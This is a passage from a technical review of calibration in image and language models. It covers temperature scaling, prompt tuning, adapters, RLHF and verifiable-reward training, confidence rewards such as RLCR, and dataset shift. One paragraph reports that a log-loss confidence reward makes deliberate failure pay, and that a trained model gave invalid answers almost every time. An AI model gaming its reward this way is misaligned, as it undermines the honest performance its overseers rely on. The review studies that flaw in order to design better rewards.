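| ViT-L/14, LAION-400M | 6.68% | 1.36% | 0.72% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION-2B | 3.17% | 2.38% | 0.85% |
| ResNet-50, YFCC-15M | 26.69% | 7.60% | 2.61% |

The borrowed temperature lowered the average ECE of all nine models. The reduction was 34 to 89 per cent of that from a temperature fitted on the task, so labels from the task still help. The best temperature was about 1.55 for one model and 1.35 for another. For each model it hardly varied between prompts or datasets, even though the datasets had between 10 and 1,000 classes.

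### Pretraining data and fine-tuning

Minderer's team found CLIP well calibrated for its accuracy, but Tu, Deng and Gedeon (2024), in *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models*, trace this to the dataset OpenAI used for pretraining. They compared 84 zero-shot CLIP models with 127 ordinary ImageNet classifiers. CLIP models pretrained on 80 million LAION pairs were clearly worse calibrated than the ordinary classifiers.

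Temperature scaling removes much of this dependence on pretraining data. Tu's team compared six pretraining datasets for one architecture, ViT-L/14. The ECE, averaged over ImageNet and several harder variants, ranged from 3 to 17 per cent before scaling and from 3 to 6 per cent afterwards. Filtering the pretraining data for quality raised accuracy but did not reliably improve calibration. The choice of prompts mattered even less after scaling. With a ViT-B/16, seven sets of prompts gave ECEs between 5 and 7 per cent before scaling, and all gave about 6 per cent afterwards.

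A single temperature does not always calibrate a model well, however. ViTamin-L, a newer image-text model and the most accurate of those its size, had an ECE of 21 per cent before scaling and 17 per cent after. SigLIP replaces CLIP's softmax with a separate yes-or-no loss for every image-text pair. At the smaller size, scaling reduced SigLIP's ECE from 8 to 5 per cent, while CLIP's stayed at 6. SigLIP's training data also differed from CLIP's, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the loss.

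Tu's team also tested 44 CLIP models fine-tuned on ImageNet. Fine-tuning raised accuracy but also raised calibration error on every test set. The team's earlier conference paper, *A Closer Look at the Robustness of Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training (CLIP)* (2024), reports lower calibration error after fine-tuning but calls the result a trade-off, so this is probably a wording error. After temperature scaling, zero-shot models remained better calibrated than fine-tuned ones of similar accuracy. A much more accurate fine-tuned model may still have lower log loss than a zero-shot one.

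Calibration depended heavily on the fine-tuning method. FLYP, which fine-tunes the model with CLIP's original image-text loss, increased calibration error and left the model overconfident even after temperature scaling. Keeping the pretraining loss is therefore not enough to preserve calibration. The error rose only slightly with LP-FT, which trains the head before the rest of the network, and WiSE-FT, which averages the fine-tuned weights with the original ones. Temperature scaling corrected both increases. Methods that train only a few parameters, including the prompt-tuning method CoOp, kept the model well calibrated.

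### Prompt tuning

CoOp replaces the words "a photo of a" with vectors learned from labelled images and leaves both of CLIP's encoders frozen. Test-time prompt tuning (TPT) needs no labels. For each new image, it takes one gradient step on the prompt to lower the entropy of the prediction, which usually raises confidence whether or not the prediction is right.

Yoon, Yoon and colleagues (2024), in *C-TPT*, measured the damage on 11 datasets and proposed a remedy. They had noticed that prompts with similar accuracy can differ widely in ECE, and that the better calibrated ones place the text vectors of the classes further apart. They measure this spread as the average distance of the N text vectors from their mean t̄:

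dispersion = (1/N) Σₖ ‖t̄ − tₖ‖.

Among prompts of similar accuracy, the correlation between dispersion and ECE averaged −0.70 for a ResNet-50 and −0.76 for a ViT-B/16. C-TPT therefore subtracts a multiple of the dispersion from the TPT loss.

| Method | ResNet-50, accuracy | ResNet-50, ECE | ViT-B/16, accuracy | ViT-B/16, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot CLIP | 55.9% | 5.6% | 63.7% | 4.4% |
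| TPT | 57.7% | 11.7% | 65.0% | 11.6% |
| C-TPT | 57.8% | 6.2% | 64.8% | 5.1% |

C-TPT kept most or all of the accuracy gain and undid most of the harm to calibration. It is less clear why dispersion helps. Text vectors that lie further apart allow larger differences between logits, which would tend to raise confidence rather than lower it. Yoon's team offers plots of the vectors as an explanation but gives no derivation.

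The team also compared C-TPT with temperature scaling. They fitted a temperature to TPT's outputs on ImageNet and reused it on the other datasets, as Levine's team had done. This lowered the ECE, but C-TPT, which uses no labels, did better on most datasets and on average. The comparison is fair if no labels are available for the task. If they are, one could fit a temperature to the task itself, which worked considerably better for zero-shot CLIP than reusing one from another dataset.

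*Bridging the Confidence Gap* (2026) learns a temperature for test-time prompt tuning from augmented views of the images. The choice of views mattered more than the choice of loss. Confidence from a single weakly altered view varied too little to give a reliable estimate, whereas three losses for aligning the confidences performed about equally well. Averaging an ensemble without the temperature improved accuracy but could harm calibration, as ensembling did for networks trained with mixup.

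### Prompts, adapters and calibration penalties

Developers can also adapt the backbone by training a small number of added weights. LoRA keeps each pretrained weight matrix fixed and adds the product of two thin matrices to it. A square matrix with 768 rows has 589,824 weights, but a rank-4 update has only 6,144. Other adapters insert small layers.

Singha, Aminbeidokhti and colleagues (2025), in *How (Mis)calibrated is your Federated CLIP and what to do about it?*, compared such methods with prompt tuning in federated learning, where many clients train on their own data and a server averages their updates. They also added two calibration penalties, MDCA and the simpler DCA. DCA penalises the gap between average confidence and accuracy in a minibatch. The table shows results for some of the methods on CIFAR-100 with 100 clients.

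| Method | What it trains | Accuracy | ECE | ECE with DCA | ECE with MDCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptFL | Prompts | 72.4% | 9.3% | 8.9% | 9.2% |
| FedOTP | Prompts | 74.8% | 14.4% | 12.7% | 14.4% |
| FedPHA | Prompts | 74.2% | 8.9% | 8.1% | 8.7% |
| AdaptFormer | Small extra layers | 82.6% | 7.0% | 6.8% | 6.9% |
| LoRA | Low-rank updates | 83.7% | 6.7% | 6.6% | 6.8% |
| DoRA | A variant of LoRA | 83.2% | 6.9% | 6.7% | 6.8% |

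Switching from prompts to adapters lowered the ECE more than either penalty did, and raised accuracy by about ten points. The penalties made almost no difference to the adapters. When the test included classes absent from training, both penalties slightly worsened the ECE of all three adapters.

The size of the ECE differences is uncertain, because Singha's team computed ECE for each client and averaged the results. If the 10,000 test images are divided among 100 clients, each client's ECE is estimated from about 100 predictions. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model makes 60 of those predictions with a confidence of 0.98 and the other 40 with an average confidence of 0.6, spread over ten of 15 bins. Its accuracy would be 83 per cent, about the same as LoRA's, and chance alone would give it an average ECE of about 8 per cent. A less accurate model makes more predictions at middling confidence,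 where chance produces larger gaps between confidence and accuracy, so prompt tuning may look worse calibrated partly because it is less accurate.

Results with far fewer clients support this suspicion. With two clients per domain on three other datasets, FedPHA had an ECE of 2.3 per cent, compared with 1.9 per cent for DoRA and 2.4 per cent for LoRA, and the three methods had similar accuracies. The same problem affects the study's finding that federated training raised CoOp's ECE on CIFAR-100 from 1.9 to 9.3 per cent. Some of the increase is probably real, since accuracy also fell from 77.9 to 72.4 per cent.

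Singha and colleagues attribute the advantage of adapters to how far training moves the logits. Changing a prompt directly moves the classes' text vectors, so clients with different data can pull the logits in different directions. Their theorem bounds the change in the probabilities by the size of the weight change times the logits' sensitivity to that change. The theorem does not prove that this product is smaller for adapters, and they acknowledge that training few parameters guarantees nothing.

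The study plotted ECE at a range of temperatures instead of fitting one for each method, so it did not settle whether the penalties help after recalibration. LoRA and DoRA had low ECE over a wide range of temperatures, so they depend less on an exact value. Zero-shot CLIP had its lowest ECE near a temperature of 0.5, while the two models for which Levine's team reported a best temperature needed values above 1. A temperature that suits one CLIP model can therefore be badly wrong for another.

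Few tests from 2026 appear to fine-tune a pretrained vision backbone with several calibration-aware losses and compare them with cross-entropy after temperature scaling. *Towards Calibrating Prompt Tuning of Vision-Language Models* (2026) adds a penalty that keeps the statistics of the tuned text vectors close to those of the original ones. For classes seen in training, this lowered CoOp's average ECE across ten datasets from 4.04 to 3.46 per cent with a ResNet-50 and from 3.15 to 2.87 per cent with a ViT-B/32. Gains this small could easily disappear after recalibration. *VOLTA* (2026), whose subtitle refers to "the surprising ineffectiveness of auxiliary losses", freezes the encoder and keeps temperature scaling as an optional last step.

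### A temperature for every image

A single temperature scales the logits of clear and blurred photographs by the same factor. *Calibration Attention*, a 2025 study by Liang and colleagues, instead trains a vision transformer to predict a temperature for each image. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and combines information from all of them in a summary vector, which a linear layer uses to compute the logits. The method adds a small two-layer network that computes a positive temperature s from the same vector, and divides the logits by s. The added network starts with s close to 1 and trains together with the rest of the model on cross-entropy plus 0.1 times the Brier score. This sum is a proper loss because both terms are proper.

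The study also tested other losses before and after ordinary temperature scaling. The table shows ECE on CIFAR-100 in per cent. DeiT and Swin are variants of the vision transformer.

| Training | ViT | DeiT | Swin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 13.1 → 3.3 | 7.5 → 3.5 | 3.5 → 2.5 |
| Label smoothing | 3.8 → 2.2 | 1.8 → 1.8 | 9.0 → 2.4 |
| Focal loss | 5.3 → 3.5 | 3.3 → 3.3 | 10.6 → 2.5 |
| MMCE | 11.5 → 2.3 | 7.9 → 2.6 | 3.5 → 2.8 |
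| Cross-entropy + Brier score | 6.9 → 3.5 | 5.5 → 3.9 | 4.6 → 2.5 |
| The same, with a temperature per image | 4.1 → 1.5 | 2.9 → 0.9 | 1.5 → 1.5 |

Before temperature scaling, focal loss and label smoothing improved the calibration of ViT and DeiT but made Swin strongly underconfident, since Swin had little overconfidence to offset. After scaling, label smoothing had a slightly lower ECE than cross-entropy for all three networks, unlike in the earlier experiments with ResNets. On CIFAR-10, it had a lower ECE only for Swin. These differences are hard to interpret because the team chose each temperature in steps of 0.1, using ECE on a small validation set. On CIFAR-10, this procedure raised Swin's ECE with cross-entropy from 1.3 to 1.9 per cent.

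The per-image temperature had the lowest ECE after scaling in every column, but the paper's results on how much it helps are inconsistent. For DeiT, ECE before scaling fell from 5.5 to 2.9 per cent in the main results but rose from 4.3 to 6.9 per cent in a second experiment with the same loss. ECE after scaling fell in both, from 3.9 to 0.9 per cent and from 2.4 to 1.5 per cent. The method therefore seems more reliable when combined with an ordinary temperature than when used in place of one.

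Because a per-image temperature uses the image's features as well as the logits, it can also reduce refinement error. Liang's team reports a modest rise in AUROC, which suggests that confidence separates right from wrong predictions somewhat better. They also found 18 to 71 per cent fewer mistakes with confidence above 0.9 on CIFAR-100, although lower confidence overall would have the same effect. A developer with a frozen backbone could fit the same small network on held-out images without retraining anything else.

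## Language models: training for honest confidence or correcting it afterwards

A language model is also a classifier. At each step it gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next, and pretraining minimises cross-entropy on these predictions over a vast body of text. But users mostly want to know how likely the model's answer is to be right. A model can express this likelihood in three ways.

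A language model directly outputs next-token probabilities, but these match the probability of an answer only when the answer is a single token. A model asked for the capital of France may divide its probability among "Paris", "It's Paris" and longer sentences with the same meaning.

Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem. The model's probabilities for the letters A to D, rescaled to add up to 1, serve as probabilities for the answer options, much like an image classifier's probabilities for its classes. In a variant called P(True), the model is given an answer and asked whether it is correct, and the probability of the word "true" is used as the probability that the answer is correct.

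A model can also state its confidence in words, such as "90 per cent sure". This works for any kind of answer, and with commercial services that return only text. But the number is generated text, and pretraining teaches a model to write the numbers that people would write, which need not match how often the model is right.

### What pretraining favours and later training spoils

Because cross-entropy is a proper loss, pretraining favours calibrated next-token probabilities. If a model gives its top answer a probability of 0.7 on a group of two-answer questions, but that answer is right only 60 per cent of the time, lowering the probability to 0.6 would reduce the loss by about 0.023 per question. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) argues that pretraining usually makes such easy improvements.

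They extend the argument to whole answers by sampling many replies to a question, grouping them by meaning and using the largest group's share of the replies as the confidence. Pretrained models were reliably well calibrated by this measure when they replied in a word or a sentence, but their calibration broke down when they reasoned step by step. They argue that a model can correct its confidence in an answer only if it can predict that answer before it starts writing, and that long reasoning makes the prediction hard.

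Developers then tune the pretrained model to follow instructions, often by reinforcement learning from human feedback. A reward model, trained on people's choices between pairs of responses, scores the language model's responses, and training raises the expected score. This objective is not proper. Suppose answer A is better than answer B in 60 per cent of similar cases, and the better answer receives a reward of 1 and the other 0. A model that gives A with probability a receives 0.6a + 0.4(1 − a) on average, which is highest at a = 1, whereas expected cross-entropy is lowest at a = 0.6. Developers usually add a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model, which weakens the incentive towards a = 1 but does not remove it.

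OpenAI reported in 2023 that such tuning had damaged GPT-4's calibration. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, found the same in newer models. The table shows their results for option probabilities on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects.

| Model | Accuracy, pretrained | Accuracy, tuned | ECE, pretrained | ECE, tuned |
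|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 6.6% | 16.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 5.7% | 10.9% |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 4.3% | 24.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 4.0% | 13.7% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 6.2% | 42.1% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 10.3% | 24.5% |

The tuned Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 42 per cent of the questions and had an ECE of 42 per cent, so it must have been almost certain of nearly every answer. (The paper describes averaging over all four options, but a model that was always certain would then have an ECE of only 21 per cent, so the figures seem to cover the chosen answer alone.)

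The team also found that tuned models are overconfident in their own answers. When the prompt attributed an answer to the user instead of the model, average confidence fell by 16 to 27 percentage points, depending on how the team elicited the confidence estimate, and the ECE fell by 10 to 26 points. Changing the attribution requires no labels or training.

Reasoning models go through another stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores 0. The usual algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. A lucky guess gets the same reward as a right answer the model was sure of, so this reward does nothing to discourage overconfidence. Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, trained Qwen3-8B this way, and its average confidence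 rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

### Changing the reward model or fine-tuning again

Some of the overconfidence comes from the reward model. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (Leng, Huang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models tend to favour responses that state high confidence, whatever their quality. The paper proposed two changes to PPO, a standard algorithm for this kind of training. PPO-M includes stated confidences in the reward model's training data, so that it learns to match them to the quality of the response. PPO-C keeps the existing reward model but adjusts each score according to how it compares with a running average of past scores. Both lowered calibration error and performed about as well as ordinary PPO.

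Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, instead restore a model's calibration after preference training. They attribute the miscalibration to "preference collapse", in which the model concentrates its probability on preferred answers and neglects others that may also be right. They fine-tune the model further on knowledge from the relevant field. This calibrates the model without lowering its performance up to a point, which they define by bounds on the ECE. Fine-tuning beyond that point for better performance makes calibration worse, so they add an ECE penalty to the loss. The penalty is computed only on the fine-tuning examples, so it could become ineffective if the model memorises them, as similar penalties do in image classifiers.

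### A reward with a Brier term

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, change the reward for reasoning models. In their method, RLCR, the model answers a question, analyses its own uncertainty and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

c − (q − c)².

A right answer with a stated confidence of 0.8 earns 1 − 0.04 = 0.96, and a wrong one earns −0.64. For an answer that is right with probability p, the expected reward is

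p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q².

The expected reward has derivative 2(p − q) with respect to the stated confidence q, so it is highest when q equals the true probability p. When p is 0.8, stating 0.8 gives an average reward of 0.64, while stating 0.6 or 1 gives 0.60.

A model could also get a perfect Brier score by always giving wrong answers with a stated confidence of 0. The correctness term in the reward prevents this. When the stated confidence q equals the probability p that the answer is right, the expected reward is p², which is 0 for an answer certain to be wrong, 0.25 for one with an even chance of being right and 0.64 for one with an 80 per cent chance. A higher chance of being right therefore always increases the expected reward, but the incentive is weak on hard questions. Raising that chance from 5 to 10 per cent adds 0.05 to the expected value of an ordinary correctness reward but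 only 0.0075 to this one.

The correctness term matters in practice. When Damani's team trained with the Brier term alone on the whole response, accuracy fell to zero.

Log loss would not be a safe replacement for the Brier term. The expected reward for honest confidence would be p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p), which is negative for every p between 0 and about 0.65, so a model would earn more by failing on purpose. In a toy task that asked for the next of several random draws, a model trained with log loss gave an invalid answer almost every time, while the Brier version was right in 34 per cent of cases. On ordinary questions the log-loss version avoided this failure but was slightly less accurate than the Brier version (59.5 against 62.1 per cent).

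*ConfTuner* (2025) instead applies a Brier score through supervised fine-tuning. The loss scores the probability the model gives to each possible confidence token, so training does not require sampling a number and then rewarding it.

### Calibration rewards against a correctness classifier

Damani's team trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often have reason to doubt its answer.

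They compared RLCR with RLVR followed by several post-hoc methods. The most powerful is a correctness classifier, a second 7B model that estimates the probability that the answer is right from the question and the first model's solution. A probe estimates the same probability with a linear function of the first model's internal features. In each table cell, the first figure is for HotpotQA and the second is an average over six other question sets.

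| Method | Accuracy | AUROC | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 39.7% / 53.3% | 0.54 / 0.54 | 0.53 / 0.41 | 53% / 40% |
| RLVR, stated confidence | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.37 / 0.46 | 37% / 46% |
| RLVR, probability of the answer's tokens | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.72 / 0.60 | 0.36 / 0.42 | 36% / 42% |
| RLVR with a probe | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.55 / 0.53 | 0.24 / 0.38 | 10% / 38% |
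| RLVR with a correctness classifier | 63.0% / 53.9% | 0.66 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.27 | 7% / 24% |
| RLCR | 62.1% / 56.2% | 0.69 / 0.68 | 0.21 / 0.21 | 3% / 21% |

The RLVR model's stated confidence has an AUROC of 0.50, so it is no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Recalibration could do little more than replace every stated confidence with the overall accuracy of 0.63, which would give a Brier score of 0.63 × 0.37 = 0.23. RLCR lowered the Brier score by 0.16. This constant forecast would have lowered it by about 0.14, and the remaining 0.02 or so comes from better separation of right and wrong answers.

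On HotpotQA, the classifier came close to RLCR, and the probability of the answer's tokens separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR did. That probability is far too high on average, but a curve fitted to a few labeled examples could correct it. The main comparison leaves out this corrected probability, which might have matched RLCR on familiar questions.

The evidence for RLCR is stronger on the other six sets. Stating a confidence of 0.63 for every answer there would give the RLVR model an average Brier score of 0.26, slightly better than the classifier's 0.27. The same constant would give the RLCR model 0.25, worse than its actual score of 0.21. The RLCR model therefore learned something about its own mistakes that carried over to new kinds of question, although an ECE of 21 per cent is still high.

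The results were less favourable to RLCR in maths. After training on 15,000 problems, it had an AUROC of 0.67 and a Brier score of 0.17 on maths questions, while the classifier had 0.78 and 0.15. On other subjects, RLCR and the better of two classifiers both had a Brier score of 0.28. A short stage of supervised training before RLCR improved its Brier score on maths to 0.14, but accuracy on other subjects fell from 50.9 to 43.8 per cent. The model often reached the right answer in its reasoning and then wrote down an unrelated number. A short extra instruction in the prompt brought accuracy back to 49.8 per cent.

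The results also depend on the model. With Qwen3-8B, RLCR had a Brier score of 0.28 on HotpotQA, better than RLVR's 0.36 but worse than the 0.24 a constant forecast would have achieved. On the six other datasets, RLCR scored 0.17 and RLVR scored 0.28.

A correctness classifier leaves the answers alone, so it cannot lower accuracy. However, a developer has to train and run a second large model.

### Recalibrating answer options and stated numbers

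Temperature scaling works on answer options as it does on image classes. If a tuned model gives option A a probability of 0.97 and each of the other three 0.01, a temperature of 2.5 lowers the 0.97 to about 0.67.

A language model may be used for thousands of tasks, and fitting a temperature for each would require labelled data from all of them. *Thermometer* (2024) trains a small network on labelled data from many tasks to predict a suitable temperature from the language model's internal features. The network can then predict a temperature for a new task without labels from that task. Levine's team reused one temperature across tasks with CLIP, whereas *Thermometer* adapts the temperature to each task, but it still relies on the new task resembling some of the old ones.

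Stated confidence is harder to correct with one number. The usual formula, given in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026), divides the log-odds of the stated confidence by T:

corrected confidence = σ(ln(q/(1 − q)) / T).

Temperature scaling cannot lower a confidence from above 0.5 to below it, however high the temperature. If a model always states 0.9 and is right 20 per cent of the time, temperature scaling can lower the ECE from 70 to 30 per cent but no further. Platt scaling also adds a shift, so it can lower the confidence to 0.2. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) shows this pattern in small models, with each method fitted on half of the data and tested on the other half.

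| Model and questions | ECE, uncorrected | ECE, temperature | ECE, Platt scaling | ECE, isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, PopQA | 56.8% | 30.2% | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, NQOpen | 55.5% | 30.4% | 1.6% | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, NQOpen | 50.7% | 24.5% | 3.6% | 5.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, MMLU | 17.6% | 2.1% | 2.6% | 7.8% |

Recalibration also helps larger models. *BAS* (2026) applied isotonic regression to the stated confidence of five models on SimpleQA, a set of obscure factual questions, and typically reduced the ECE from between 60 and 90 per cent to low single digits. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) recalibrated the probabilities of answer tokens in maths and achieved a substantial improvement with only 50 labelled examples. But a constant forecast equal to a model's average accuracy would also have a low ECE, so these results don't show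 whether the corrected confidence is useful.

### Which training gains survive recalibration

A curve that always rises leaves the ranking of answers unchanged, so AUROC offers a test of what recalibration can and cannot replace. If a calibration reward raises the AUROC of a model's stated confidence, temperature or Platt scaling of the original model's numbers could not have done the same. (*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) reports small losses of AUROC from temperature scaling itself, but these must come from something else, such as rounding.)

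Some of the gains are real by this test. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) compares RLVR with five confidence-based methods for training Qwen3-8B on maths. RLVR had an average AUROC of 0.73 on eight maths benchmarks and 0.64 on eight general ones, while RLCR reached 0.82 and 0.69. Three of the other confidence-based methods also beat RLVR on both groups, but the fourth did worse on both.

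The same study found that these methods teach a model little about when to use confidence values it rarely states, because the expected gradient for stating a value is proportional to the probability of stating it. A model that states 0.3 once in a thousand answers, for example, hardly learns when 0.3 would be right. Before reinforcement learning, fewer than 5 per cent of stated confidences were below 0.5, even though many answers were wrong. During training with three of the methods, the ECE fell from about 25 per cent to between 8 and 14 per cent, but the AUROC also fell. The training batches contained only questions that the model sometimes got right and sometimes got wrong, which may explain why the AUROC looked worse there than on the benchmarks.

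Wang's team therefore adds a stage of supervised training first. They sample 50 answers to each question and set each answer's target confidence halfway between the model's success rate on that question and the answer's own score, which is 1 if right and 0 if wrong. If the model solves a question 40 per cent of the time, a right answer gets a target of 0.7 and a wrong one 0.2. They then train on equal numbers of examples for each target value. Starting RLCR from this model lowered its ECE from 14.5 to 8.6 per cent on maths and from 31.2 to 18.2 per cent on general questions, and raised its AUROC by four and two points respectively.

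But some of RLCR's advantage in ranking may come from how researchers read the confidence. A sampled number discards information. If a model would say "0.9" with a probability of 0.7 and "0.6" with a probability of 0.3, the average is 0.81, but any one reply contains only 0.9 or 0.6. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (Fan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) compares the sampled number with the average for versions of Qwen3-8B. DCPO, the method from Ma's team, rewards the answer and the confidence separately.

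| Training and task | AUROC, sampled number | AUROC, average number | ECE, average number |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLVR, maths | 0.775 | 0.864 | 19.2% |
| RLCR, maths | 0.831 | 0.852 | 16.3% |
| DCPO, maths | 0.848 | 0.858 | 18.8% |
| RLVR, code | 0.753 | 0.833 | 15.5% |
| RLCR, code | 0.815 | 0.818 | 8.0% |
| DCPO, code | 0.776 | 0.849 | 15.2% |

With the average, the model trained only to be correct ranked its answers about as well as the models trained for calibration. Its ECE was higher than RLCR's, but a fitted curve might remove the difference. This is the best evidence so far that post-hoc correction can replace a calibration reward on familiar tasks, provided the user can see the model's token probabilities. The evidence is indirect, because the main comparison does not include a fitted curve. The models were small by current standards.

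Fan's own method, CREDO, reserves two tokens and uses their relative probability as the confidence. Because this number is not sampled, training can reduce its squared error directly. When each model answered only the half of the maths questions on which it was most confident, CREDO was right 98.6 per cent of the time, compared with 95.2 per cent for RLCR and 92.7 per cent for RLVR. Recalibration cannot close such a gap, but averaging several sampled confidences might close part of it, since RLCR and RLVR used sampled numbers here and many of them were tied.

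Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, train for ranking alone. Right answers earn a positive reward and wrong ones a negative reward, and the size of either grows with the answer's rank by confidence. In a batch of 100 answers, the size ranges from 0.01 for the least confident to 5.19 for the most confident. The team reports a better balance between errors and unanswered questions than with RLVR or RLCR, on both familiar and unfamiliar tasks. A model trained this way would still need a fitted curve to turn its scores into probabilities, so the approach amounts to "refine, then calibrate" for language models.

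Users of text-only services cannot average over tokens or run a probe, so the developer has to build the correction into the model. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) fits a probe to a reasoning model's internal features, replaces the confidences in the model's own responses with the probe's estimates, and fine-tunes the model on the result. This lowered the ECE of Qwen3-14B from 17.8 to 2.4 per cent on familiar questions and from 54.2 to 11.3 per cent on others. A probe's estimates are not always more informative than the model's stated confidence, however. For a model that forecasts events, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) reports an ECE of 4.4 per cent for a probe and 9.3 per cent for the stated probability, but almost the same AUROC (0.756 and 0.758), so Platt scaling of the stated probability might have worked just as well.

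## When test data differ from the calibration data

A recalibration method learns from labelled examples how far a network's probabilities are off, so it is reliable only on later cases that resemble those examples. Later cases can differ when a hospital buys a new scanner, a camera lens gets dirty or users ask about new subjects, a change researchers call dataset shift. Karandikar and colleagues argue that training for calibration keeps probabilities better calibrated under shift than post-hoc recalibration does, and they call this a "fundamental motivation" for switching to calibration-aware training.

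### A fixed correction and falling accuracy

Suppose a network sorts scans into two classes. After temperature scaling, it has a confidence of 0.90 and is right 90 per cent of the time. A new scanner then produces noisier images, and accuracy falls to 65 per cent. The noise also shrinks the logits slightly, but confidence falls only to 0.85. The temperature stays the same because refitting it requires labels, which the new scans lack. The network is now overconfident by 20 percentage points. Its log loss is 0.77, worse than the 0.69 it would get by assigning each class a probability of 0.5 every time.

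A higher temperature would correct the new scans. Lowering confidence from 0.85 to 0.65 reduces the log-odds from 1.73 to 0.62, which requires dividing the logits by a further 2.8. But on scans from the old scanner, the same division would lower confidence from 0.90 to 0.69 while accuracy stayed at 90 per cent, so no single temperature suits both scanners.

A network trained with a calibration-aware loss doesn't change after deployment either. It can do better only if its confidence was lower from the start or falls further on the noisy scans.

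### Corrupted images

*Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019) compared many methods for estimating uncertainty on shifted data. The researchers knew of no earlier comparison that was both rigorous and large. Later work often cites their finding that temperature scaling can perform poorly under shift, which Karandikar's team reproduced in 2021.

That team used CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, which apply corruptions such as noise, blur and fog to the ordinary test images at five levels of severity, without changing the labels. Networks trained for calibration had a lower ECE on these images than cross-entropy networks, with or without temperature scaling. Soft AvUC and the soft-binned ECE did best on the ordinary test sets, but focal loss and MMCE had the lowest ECE on the corrupted images.

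Soft AvUC did best on three shifted versions of ImageNet, but the differences are small and the plotted comparison leaves out temperature scaling. On ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys and other renditions, every loss had an ECE between 22 and 24 per cent and an error rate of about 78 per cent, so the choice of loss mattered far less than the shift. Karandikar's team concluded that they could not recommend any one loss for shifted data.

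*Neighborhood Smoothing for Calibration* also tested its eight losses on corrupted images. The table shows the ECE (in per cent) for five of them, averaged over all corruptions and severities.

| Network and dataset | Cross-entropy | Focal loss | Label smoothing | MMCE | NeSCal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 15.9 | 8.9 | 13.8 | 8.8 | 16.0 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-10 | 17.4 | 10.7 | 14.4 | 9.5 | 16.1 |
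| ResNet-50, CIFAR-100 | 21.4 | 12.8 | 16.5 | 21.4 | 18.6 |
| WideResNet, CIFAR-100 | 25.5 | 16.1 | 17.8 | 24.0 | 19.0 |
| ResNet-50, Tiny-ImageNet | 22.2 | 13.9 | 15.2 | 20.4 | 17.2 |

The first row resembles the scanner example. The cross-entropy network's accuracy fell from 93.7 per cent on ordinary images to 71.7 per cent on corrupted ones. If it was overconfident throughout, its average confidence on the corrupted images was still about 88 per cent.

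Focal loss or MMCE had the lowest ECE in every row, as in Karandikar's CIFAR experiments. One of the two also had the lowest NLL in each of the four CIFAR settings. NeSCal, which smooths predictions between similar training examples, had the highest accuracy on corrupted images in four of the five settings, but never the lowest ECE. The paper gives one corruption figure per loss, not separate figures before and after temperature scaling, so it does not show how much of the advantage would remain after recalibration.

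Kalampalikis and colleagues compared their single-stage method, COG, directly with post-hoc methods that they fitted on ordinary validation images. They tested on the corrupted CIFAR images and on rotated house numbers from SVHN. The COG results are for the version that slows the learning of the last layer. Each cell gives NLL and then ECE.

| Method | Rotated SVHN | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-100-C |
|---|---|---|---|
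| Ordinary training | 5.29 / 43.8% | 2.03 / 20.7% | 5.70 / 41.9% |
| Temperature scaling | 3.05 / 35.9% | 1.19 / 16.2% | 3.32 / 30.9% |
| Matrix scaling | 2.14 / 23.9% | 0.84 / 7.6% | 29.62 / 65.4% |
| Label smoothing | 2.19 / 34.6% | 1.03 / 11.4% | 2.54 / 11.2% |
| COG, last layer | 2.43 / 29.6% | 1.57 / 20.5% | 2.88 / 22.9% |

Temperature scaling reduced the overconfidence on all three datasets but did not remove it. Matrix scaling did better on the first two, where it had the best average rank of all twelve methods for accuracy, NLL and Brier score, even though it was fitted without any shifted images. Label smoothing ranked first on CIFAR-100-C, but the post-hoc results there are unreliable because of the fitting problems on CIFAR-100 described earlier.

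These results are evidence against the general claim that post-hoc methods fail under shift. But no method achieved much on the rotated digits. Assigning a probability of 10 per cent to every digit gives an NLL of 2.30, and only matrix scaling and label smoothing in the table beat it. COG's last-layer version was also less accurate than ordinary training on CIFAR-10-C, at 68.8 per cent compared with 74.3 per cent, although the two were within a percentage point of each other on ordinary images.

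### BERT and RoBERTa on unfamiliar text

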